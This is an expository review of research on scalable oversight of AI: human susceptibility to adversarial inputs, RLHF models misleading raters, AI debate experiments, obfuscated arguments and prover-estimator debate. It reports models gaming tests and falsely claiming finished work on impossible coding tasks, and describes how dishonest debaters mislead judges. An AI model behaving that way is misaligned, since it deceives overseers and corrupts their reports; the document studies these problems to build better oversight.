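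In one of these experiments, the question had no sensible answer because the photograph could show something unrelated to it, such as an omelet. The faintest alterations changed each color value by no more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. With these, people chose the answer the alteration was designed to favor on 52% of trials, while a classifier not used to design the images did so on 85.3%. When participants had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even with stronger alterations.

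Earlier work had cast doubt on the idea that people and classifiers share these weaknesses. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and classifiers on adversarial images was weak, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for their choice of images and answer options. The omelet experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues is a partial reply. People chose differently between the same two images depending on which object they were looking for, which a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain.

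A bias of 2 points is negligible for one judge, but it pushes every judge in the same direction, so pooling their votes amplifies it. If 1,001 people voted independently and each had a 52% chance of choosing the favored image, that image would win about 90% of the time. The bias has this effect only on questions where people would otherwise be evenly split. On a question with a clear answer, such as whether the photograph shows an omelet, the vote would still be right.

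The images were also designed to fool machines, and they affected people only incidentally. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people with unlimited time resisted them. Human vision may really be more robust, or it may have weaknesses of its own that alterations designed for classifiers don't exploit. Training on human approval targets people more directly, so these experiments don't set an upper limit on how far it could mislead them.

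### Programs that steer people's choices

Search aimed at human behavior has larger effects. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied programs that learned to influence people in simple games. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and found out after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not simply reward one square more often. The 157 players chose the square the program was steering them toward on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The program had never played against a person before. It reached 76% against simulated players.

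The players learned the rewards only for the squares they chose, and they drew a sensible conclusion from evidence that the program controlled. Ought's judges were in a similar position when they read two quotes about the film's activists and concluded that the activists were teenagers.

A second game tested attention by asking participants to press a key whenever a common shape appeared and hold back when they saw a rare one. They made an average of 9.5 errors in 350 trials when the shapes came in random order and 11.7, almost a quarter more, when the program chose the order. The program did not change how often each shape appeared and had no information about how a particular person was doing. A scheme that lets an AI system decide the order in which a judge sees material gives that system the same kind of influence.

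In the third game, people could invest money with the program over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the program decided how much to pay back. A program that had learned to maximize its own earnings made more than one that paid back random amounts. Another program, which had learned to even out the earnings, left a smaller gap between its earnings and the investor's. Developers can therefore use the same ability to predict people to serve them or exploit them, depending on the goal they set for the program.

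### Raters misled by trained models

The games have no verdict that could be true or false, but Wen and colleagues measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after a model was trained with RLHF. Their models were small, dated from 2023, and are long out of date, so the study is no longer a good measure of what AI systems do. It is still one of the few that measured how such training affects the accuracy of human judges.

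In the reading task, 35 people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Participants earned more for correct judgments, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether the model had been through RLHF.

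Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built for that task and the other with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they used a simple automatic check in place of human ratings, and it agreed with the participants' verdicts almost as well as the participants agreed with one another.

| | Wrong answers approved: before | After | All verdicts that were wrong: before | After |
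|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. They also became more confident, approving more of the wrong answers with complete certainty.

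Carelessness doesn't explain the results. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540. Between 71% and 90% of people, depending on the task, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible participants didn't produce the effect. As a further check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

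Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since criticised the training used in the reading experiment. They tried to build on the experiment and found that the model had seen only a short opening piece of each story during training. In 86 to 88% of cases, that piece did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model had seen none of the story, so it could not reward answers for being correct. They then trained a newer model, asking it to reason before answering and giving both it and the general reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

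*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that popular training software often truncates them. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. They still regard the misleading behavior as unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

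Much of the dispute is about whether the model could have won approval by being right. Given the full story, it could learn to find correct answers, but given only the opening, it usually had to guess and make the guess sound convincing, so the search had few correct answers to find. The critics' result is good evidence that training on approval need not mislead people when the system can do the task. But oversight schemes are also meant for tasks on which an AI system often fails and its judges can't easily tell.

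The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, and they retrained the model in only one of the study's three settings. They found a milder version of the same problem in the programming task, where training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The increases in the table show what can happen to raters when a model is trained under poor conditions, but they are a bad estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

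Later experiments have looked for ways to reduce these misjudgments. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people answers from an AI system that was right half the time. They accepted more answers when they could also read the system's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, would be 50% if people accepted answers at random. False trust was much higher with one-sided explanations than in the other conditions, and lowest when the explanation gave points for and against the answer.

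Developers can also change the training instead of the judge. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model learns from evaluators of varying quality, each labeled by strictness, and developers then use the model with the label for a strict evaluator. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people who are wrong, this lowered the false-positive rate from 47.9% to 21.6%. Results varied widely across the nine training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The method also requires knowing which evaluators are strict, which is hard to establish when they all share a blind spot.

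### Errors that no person would make

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the AI safety research needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe. In this research, unlike in experiments with reading questions, often nobody can look up the right answer. Because people misjudge some of this work in systematic ways, agents trained on their judgments will make errors that reviewers with the same weaknesses will tend to miss. Reviewers miss human researchers' errors too, so the argument also depends on AI errors being harder to spot.

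Reviewers might misjudge AI agents' research partly because agents can make mistakes no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could infer the test's purpose from the filename. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Information can also leak less visibly, since models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice. Agents could also use concepts that people can't follow at all, or produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

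The last premise is that nobody can count on finding the errors before they do harm. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a substance called the luminiferous ether, and they gave up the idea only after new experiments and a new theory. That mistake did little harm in the decades it lasted, but if a safety assessment is too favorable, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

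The premise about unfamiliar errors is less certain than the rest. A strange error can also be easy to notice, and reviewers can learn to look for it. One who has heard of the file-name problem can check for it in seconds. But training on reviewers' approval makes the problem more serious, because their feedback removes only the strange errors they notice.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples of bad behavior in models from early 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure how often reviewers miss the misbehavior, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They propose measuring detection with an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another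 team tries to find them with AI assistance. To test the premise about unfamiliar errors, experimenters would also have to include equally serious human errors and compare how often the same reviewers caught each kind.

### Showing the judge very little

Long documents give a search more chances to find something that people misjudge, so one proposed defense is to limit how much each judge sees. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* discusses this idea in a summary of Paul Christiano's approach to AI safety, as Saunders understood it from blog posts and discussions. In amplification, the overseer is the person who answers the small questions. A high-bandwidth overseer reads a lot of material at once and relies on ordinary judgment, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only a tiny piece of information at a time.

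Small inputs are safer partly because there are fewer possible ones. A message of 20 yes-or-no items has about a million possible forms, so researchers could test how judges respond to a large share of them and write rules for the ones that cause trouble. Short messages also leave less room to flatter, confuse or tire the reader. But the number of possible messages grows very fast with length. Ought's quotes could be up to 200 characters long, and lowercase letters and spaces alone can form about 10<sup>286</sup> strings of that length. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but there are still far too many readable ones to test, and a message short enough to test exhaustively has almost no room for an argument.

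A strict limit also doesn't specify who chooses the excerpts. A review of 5,000 characters contains 4,801 different excerpts of 200 characters. If only 1% gave a false impression, a dishonest expert could still choose from 48 accurate but misleading quotations. A dishonest debater might also spread a flaw over so many steps that nobody can find it, a problem seen in debate experiments. In both cases, each message can be harmless by itself.

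This protection deprives the judge of context, which led Ought's judges to accept false claims and reject true ones. According to Saunders, Christiano accepts that a low-bandwidth overseer would be worse at some tasks, such as translating a sentence from small fragments of it. Developers may not use the restriction if it makes an AI system much less capable than its competitors. Dividing tasks more cleverly might recover some of the lost ability, but somebody has to work out how before the scheme can be used at all. Other schemes let judges see more and try to tolerate some errors.

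The division also has to keep the system corrigible, meaning open to correction by the people it works for. Suppose someone splits the question "What does the user want the system to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" The system would then act on its own, possibly wrong, estimate of the user's values, even where the user would have wanted something else. The split looks sensible, though, and an overseer who saw only one of the two smaller questions would have no reason to object.

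## Debates judged by people

Debaters have a reason to point out when their opponent hides a relevant fact or quotes a passage out of context, because doing so can win them the debate. The judge still has to understand the objection and decide whether it succeeds. Since 2019, researchers have been testing how well people do this. Some trials found no benefit from debate, while in another, debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. The trials differed in what judges could see, how well the debaters argued, and what the researchers compared debate with.

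### Early trials without a benefit

Two trials from 2022, now mainly of historical interest, found that debate did not help. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), took its questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fourteen experienced writers read the texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they wrote short arguments for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, each backed by up to three quotes.

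The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could look at the story, but it was far too long to read in that time. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotes, and the story with both quotes and arguments. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotes but no arguments. In a later survey, workers who said they had read the quotes were more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

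These judges read two separate arguments, because neither writer answered the other. One question was what showed a space pilot's humility. The writer defending the right answer described his surprise when someone recognized him in an exclusive bar. The writer defending the wrong answer described his indifference to a gold watch he received at a banquet. Both arguments sound plausible, and nobody explained why the watch was irrelevant. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies to be useful. However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that a follow-up trial with two turns also did not improve accuracy significantly.

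### Skilled debaters and a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success, in an experiment that changed several things at once. The debates were again about QuALITY stories, but the judges could not open the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the quotes the debaters chose, which software checked against the text. The debaters answered each other over several rounds, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

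The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly statistically significant difference. On average, they saw only 3.5% of the story text in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. The researchers estimated from participants' comments on the questions that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

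Judges also gave probabilities, and the researchers scored them. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of p after asking for t further rounds scored

log<sub>2</sub>(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Assigning 80% to the correct answer after two further rounds scores −0.42, and assigning it 20% scores −2.42, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where the judge questions a single human adviser. Judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start.

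Adding an opponent helped mostly because the human advisers lied convincingly. In consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, judges accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when the adviser argued for it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge never got the decisive evidence from the adviser, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

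Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer, so an opponent had little to add.

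Judges in the human debates made some mistakes that better rules could prevent. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

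The trial was not tightly controlled. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancies only in June, and different people took part at different times. The judges were also unusually well prepared. They also took part as debaters, learned the right answer after every session, and were ranked on a leaderboard. Each judge in the better half was right in at least 90% of human debates, and workers hired by the task should not be expected to do as well.

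### Stronger model debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate helped judges when the debaters were models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and at most 900 words, so neither gave the judge more to read. As before, the judges could not see the story.

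The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training period, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. These judges gave 953 verdicts in the test and were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the whole story get at least 89% of such questions right, so the debates brought the judges close to readers' accuracy.

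Model debaters may have done better here than in the earlier trial because the procedure selected for persuasive arguments. In tests with model judges, Khan and colleagues found that selecting harder for persuasiveness made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. In consultancy, a more persuasive adviser defends the wrong answer better, and no opponent replies. In a debate both sides improve, but the side defending the right answer improves more because the text supports it. When human judges reached the wrong verdict after a debate, the most common reason was still a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotes.

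Judges gained nothing from being able to question the debaters, even though this let them steer a debate toward whatever confused them. Their confidence was more useful, since 94% of the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence were right. These made up 65% of all verdicts. An oversight scheme could accept these verdicts and spend more effort on the others.

Both successful trials relied on checked quotes. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Many questions about AI systems have no equivalent of a text that software can search. In both trials, the debaters' only advantage was that they had read a story the judge hadn't. A judge who could understand the story if allowed to read it is in a better position than one who has to rule on mathematics she can't follow.

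It is also unclear how much the arguments helped judges, as opposed to the quotes. Parrish and colleagues' workers did best with quotes alone, and the main comparisons in the two later trials didn't include judges who saw the debaters' quotes without the arguments. But the quotes can't explain all of debate's advantage over consultancy, because the human advisers in Michael and colleagues' trial quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did.

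### Judges who already have an opinion

Fictional stories suit these experiments because judges have no opinions about them. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started with a probability between 45% and 55%. People who supervise AI systems will often have views on a question before they hear any arguments, and those views affect how good the arguments seem to them.

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann measured how people's prior beliefs affect their ratings of arguments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. They asked people how far they agreed with eight political claims, for example that abortion should be legal, and had them rate an argument for each claim. Good arguments gave relevant statistics or causes. Bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher,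 but their agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. The result was the same when participants rated the arguments before stating their opinions.

Some of this may be reasonable, because a person who has good evidence that a claim is false is right to suspect that an argument for it contains a mistake she hasn't noticed. That defense works less well for a third experiment, which used arguments that included evidence for both sides. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version that ended with their own view. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne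 and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

These participants rated one argument at a time, about policies on which there may be no correct answer. A judge in a debate compares two opposing arguments about the same question, and the weaknesses of a bad argument may be easier to see next to a good one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate can help people who already disagree about a subject. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, recruited from 650 candidates. They decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, which was again randomly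 assigned the right or wrong side. The AI systems had reference material to cite. After quality checks, there were 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, skeptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after talking to the adviser. For skeptics alone, the difference was not significant.

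Debate did better than an adviser mainly because it led judges to abandon right answers less often. Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions in both formats, but they abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of adviser sessions and only 8.6% of debates. Debate showed no sign of being better at correcting firmly held mistakes. Of the judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident, 33% switched to the right answer after a debate and 42% after talking to an adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

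Before receiving any help, skeptics were right almost as often as mainstream judges, so a person's general outlook was a poor predictor of whether she would misjudge a particular claim. A harder test would use claims that one group nearly always gets wrong, which are also the claims that trained debaters would have most reason to exploit.

### What debate has to beat

The human trials that found a benefit all compared debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time.

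| Who argued, and about what | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, about stories | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4, about stories | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo, about stories | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, about COVID-19 claims | 70% | 60% | 61–63% |

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Ordinary assistants are seldom wrong half the time on questions people ask them, and they usually argue for the answer they were trained to give. The COVID-19 trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability p, and judges go on trusting it to the same degree, their accuracy is

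0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

The formula matches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7 and gives 79% when the adviser is right 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything that adviser said would be right 90% of the time. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' human advisers gives a break-even point of about 86%, assuming the advisers argued for each side equally often. These trials therefore give no reason to replace an assistant with a debate on questions the assistant usually answers correctly.

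If training may have taught the assistant to exploit its judges, the important figure becomes how often people catch a wrong answer. They did so in only 37% of sessions with the GPT-4o adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. She may not know how often the model is wrong on questions like hers, and she can't work it out from answers she can't check.

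Kenton and colleagues tried a fairer comparison with model judges, in which the adviser chose which answer to defend. The judges believed the adviser about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse if the choice was right and much better if it was wrong. If the judges' decisions were used as training rewards, debate would therefore be less likely than a lone adviser to reinforce the model's existing mistakes. In the human trials described here, the experimenters always assigned the sides, so the results don't show whether people would react the same way.

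Comparing debate with no help at all has a different weakness. Khan and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the stories, so almost any accurate information would have helped them. Their 28-point gain shows that debate can pass on information that only the debaters have. In the COVID-19 trial, judges already knew something about the subject, and they gained 7 points over their first answers.

### Models in the judge's seat

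Researchers often use a language model as the judge because human trials are slow. Kenton and colleagues tested debate this way on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat having the judge answer alone where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but even then it did not beat giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, its advantage over the judge answering alone was small or absent.

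Trials on this scale can show which features of a debate matter and which probably don't. They suggest, for example, that the large gains seen when the story is hidden from the judge may not carry over to questions where the judge lacks skill instead of information. But Kenton and colleagues suspected that their model judges were at a disadvantage, because developers train models to answer questions and seldom to judge debates. They called for studies with human judges to test this.

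People and models respond differently to debates. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were right after 88% of debates, compared with 76% for the best model judge. After consultancies, the figures were 78% and 54%. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but had mixed effects on model judges. Newer models will do better, but higher accuracy wouldn't make their mistakes more like people's.

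A model judge can be as accurate as people and still make different mistakes. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the debates that people had judged, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people, but it reached the same verdict as they did in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree in 58% of cases, so the model shared relatively few of the people's errors. After consultancies, agreement was 52.2%, about what random guessing would produce. Telling the model to adopt the background and beliefs of a particular human judge raised this to 64.7% but didn't improve agreement on debates. A developer can't use a model judge with this record to find out which arguments mislead people.

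Two more recent studies used models as judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debates about code and logic improved on simpler methods only when the judge's ability was above some threshold. Irving and Askell had suspected such a threshold for people, but a threshold measured on models doesn't show whether people are above or below it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has a model judge evaluate one proposed answer, with or without a critic's argument, to produce a reward for training. This is closer to how developers would use debate than having a judge choose between two prepared answers.

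### Winning through ambiguity

In all these trials the debaters argued briefly, and nobody had trained them over many rounds to defeat human judges. An earlier project at OpenAI paid more attention to what a determined liar can do. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes its first phase, in the second half of 2019. The team wanted rules that would let people get correct answers from experts in fields they didn't know. People debated physics problems in front of human judges, and the team changed the rules whenever the dishonest side found a way to win. Because the aim was to find weaknesses, the project produced no accuracy figure to compare with the later trials.

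Finding suitable judges was also difficult. Workers hired online often missed the point or didn't pay attention, so the team accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who could have solved the debated problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters often won by being vague. Suppose one claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this by saying there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If her opponent challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Either list looks fine, and since the debate follows only one branch, the judge never sees that she counted 5 twice.

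The team's remedy was cross-examination. Each time an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, and quote its answers to the judge. In the example, the opponent would ask one copy for the primes between 0 and 5 and another for those between 5 and 10. If both lists include 5, the judge can see the contradiction without knowing much mathematics. The dishonest debater has to either settle the details in advance, which exposes the flaw, or risk giving inconsistent answers.

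Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the researchers had a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answer on the debater's behalf. This rewarded debaters for writing clear notes about what they meant, but honest teammates could still contradict each other through a misunderstanding. The later accuracy trials let judges ask questions but did not include cross-examination of earlier copies, so it is still unclear how much such cross-examination improves human verdicts.

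In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Like the original result, this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the false step in an opponent's argument. In the physics debates, honest debaters sometimes could not find it.

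### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can build a long argument that must contain an error, without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the flawed step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

The simplest recipe uses logic. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

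1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

A debater might argue for a false claim F in two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one step must be wrong. The error is in the second step if A is true and in the first if A is false, since in logic "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't say which step to reject.

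She can then defend each step in the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. This gives four steps, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

Other obfuscated arguments exploit problems that are hard to compute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims about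 the ranges is false, but neither knows which one.

Learning to distrust arguments that look like these two might not protect a judge, because the OpenAI team found that people could also build obfuscated arguments in ordinary language. The team did so for all the physics questions it was studying. These arguments consisted of many plausible steps about such things as icebergs or a ball on a string. Honest physics arguments are also long, so the two kinds looked much the same to the judge. In both, one debater said that an error was unlikely, the other said that there must be one somewhere, and nearly every step that anyone checked was correct.

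The honest debater could object that the whole approach looks suspicious, perhaps because she knows from experience that it makes the problem needlessly complicated. But a layperson can't check that intuition, and a dishonest debater could make the same objection to a sound argument. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors, so its examples don't show how often a dishonest debater would succeed against a new opponent.

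Questions about stories leave little opportunity for this tactic, since the sessions in Michael and colleagues' trial averaged about 1,000 words and a single quote could expose many lies. The judges' 84% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about debates over long technical arguments. The problem also affects amplification. A model can split a question into subquestions that it doesn't know how to answer, and an outside observer would see a tree that looks like one supporting a correct conclusion.

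The OpenAI team concluded that people can trust a large argument if it is still small enough for a thorough search to find any error, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues based their remedy on the second condition.

### Prover-estimator debate

In their scheme, one AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but doesn't have to identify the false one. It can also say how these probabilities depend on each other, for instance that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. In the next round the prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge.

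The prover gains points for correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses points for getting this wrong, with the amount depending on the size of the error. Suppose the estimator gives each of the four steps in the obfuscated argument a 75% chance of being true, and the prover picks one and says that 75% is too low. The prover gains 0.25 if the step is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. The average gain is zero, because the prover can't locate the error either.

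An honest prover is in a stronger position because, if it knows all four steps are true, it can say "too low" for any of them and gain 0.25 every time. The estimator therefore loses by doubting a sound argument. In the full scheme, a person's verdict settles only the last round. Points in earlier rounds depend on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier ones. Later rounds count for more, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses.

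Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator can compete on average with a dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power. The most restrictive assumption is that the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one in which small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small.

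Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the question is whether most studies did. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of a fatal flaw in each study creates at most a 4% chance that the majority changes, however many studies there are. In a proof with ten steps that all have to hold, ρ is 10, and it grows with the number of steps. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, the drug question needs about 1,000 debates and the ten-step proof about 100,000.

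The scheme rejects a true answer if the prover has only an unstable argument for it. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but it could exclude many correct answers that rest on long chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computer-checked proofs could be used for mathematical steps, leaving debate for weighing the kind of evidence found in experimental science.

The prover must also know the answers to all the subclaims in its argument, and training must bring both systems close to their best strategies. Even then, the guarantee holds on average over many questions and can fail in a particular debate. An earlier version of the theory defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version.

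Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave practical experiments to future work, and no published trial appears to have tested the scheme with human judges. A human judge would be context-limited, like the people who saw a few quotes from a film review, even though she would only have to settle one small, seemingly easy question at the end, such as which version of a software library a program uses. The theorem assumes her answer is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they still have to solve.

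## Groups of judges who discuss or vote

A developer could put the last question of a prover-estimator debate to several people instead of one, and have them vote either straight away or after discussing it. Voting reduces random errors, and weighting the votes by confidence helps if the people who feel sure are more often right. Neither kind of voting removes systematic errors. Discussion might, because one member may notice what the others have missed, but she may also give in to them.

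### When somebody can prove the answer

Groups have done best on logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people pick E and 4. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists three earlier studies of this task. In those studies, about 9%, 9% and 20% of people solved it alone, compared with 70%, 50% and 63% in groups.

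In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) investigated how groups reach the right answer to a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. If only 9% of people know the answer, a majority vote will almost always be wrong, so these groups did more than count opinions.

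Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% solved it after talking in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups included somebody who already had the answer, and all eleven adopted it. In five of them, one person convinced a group that had agreed on the wrong answer. Three more groups found the solution although none of their members had. (The researchers left out a group that had a correct member but rejected the expected answer, on the grounds that a widower, for example, might be neither married nor unmarried.)

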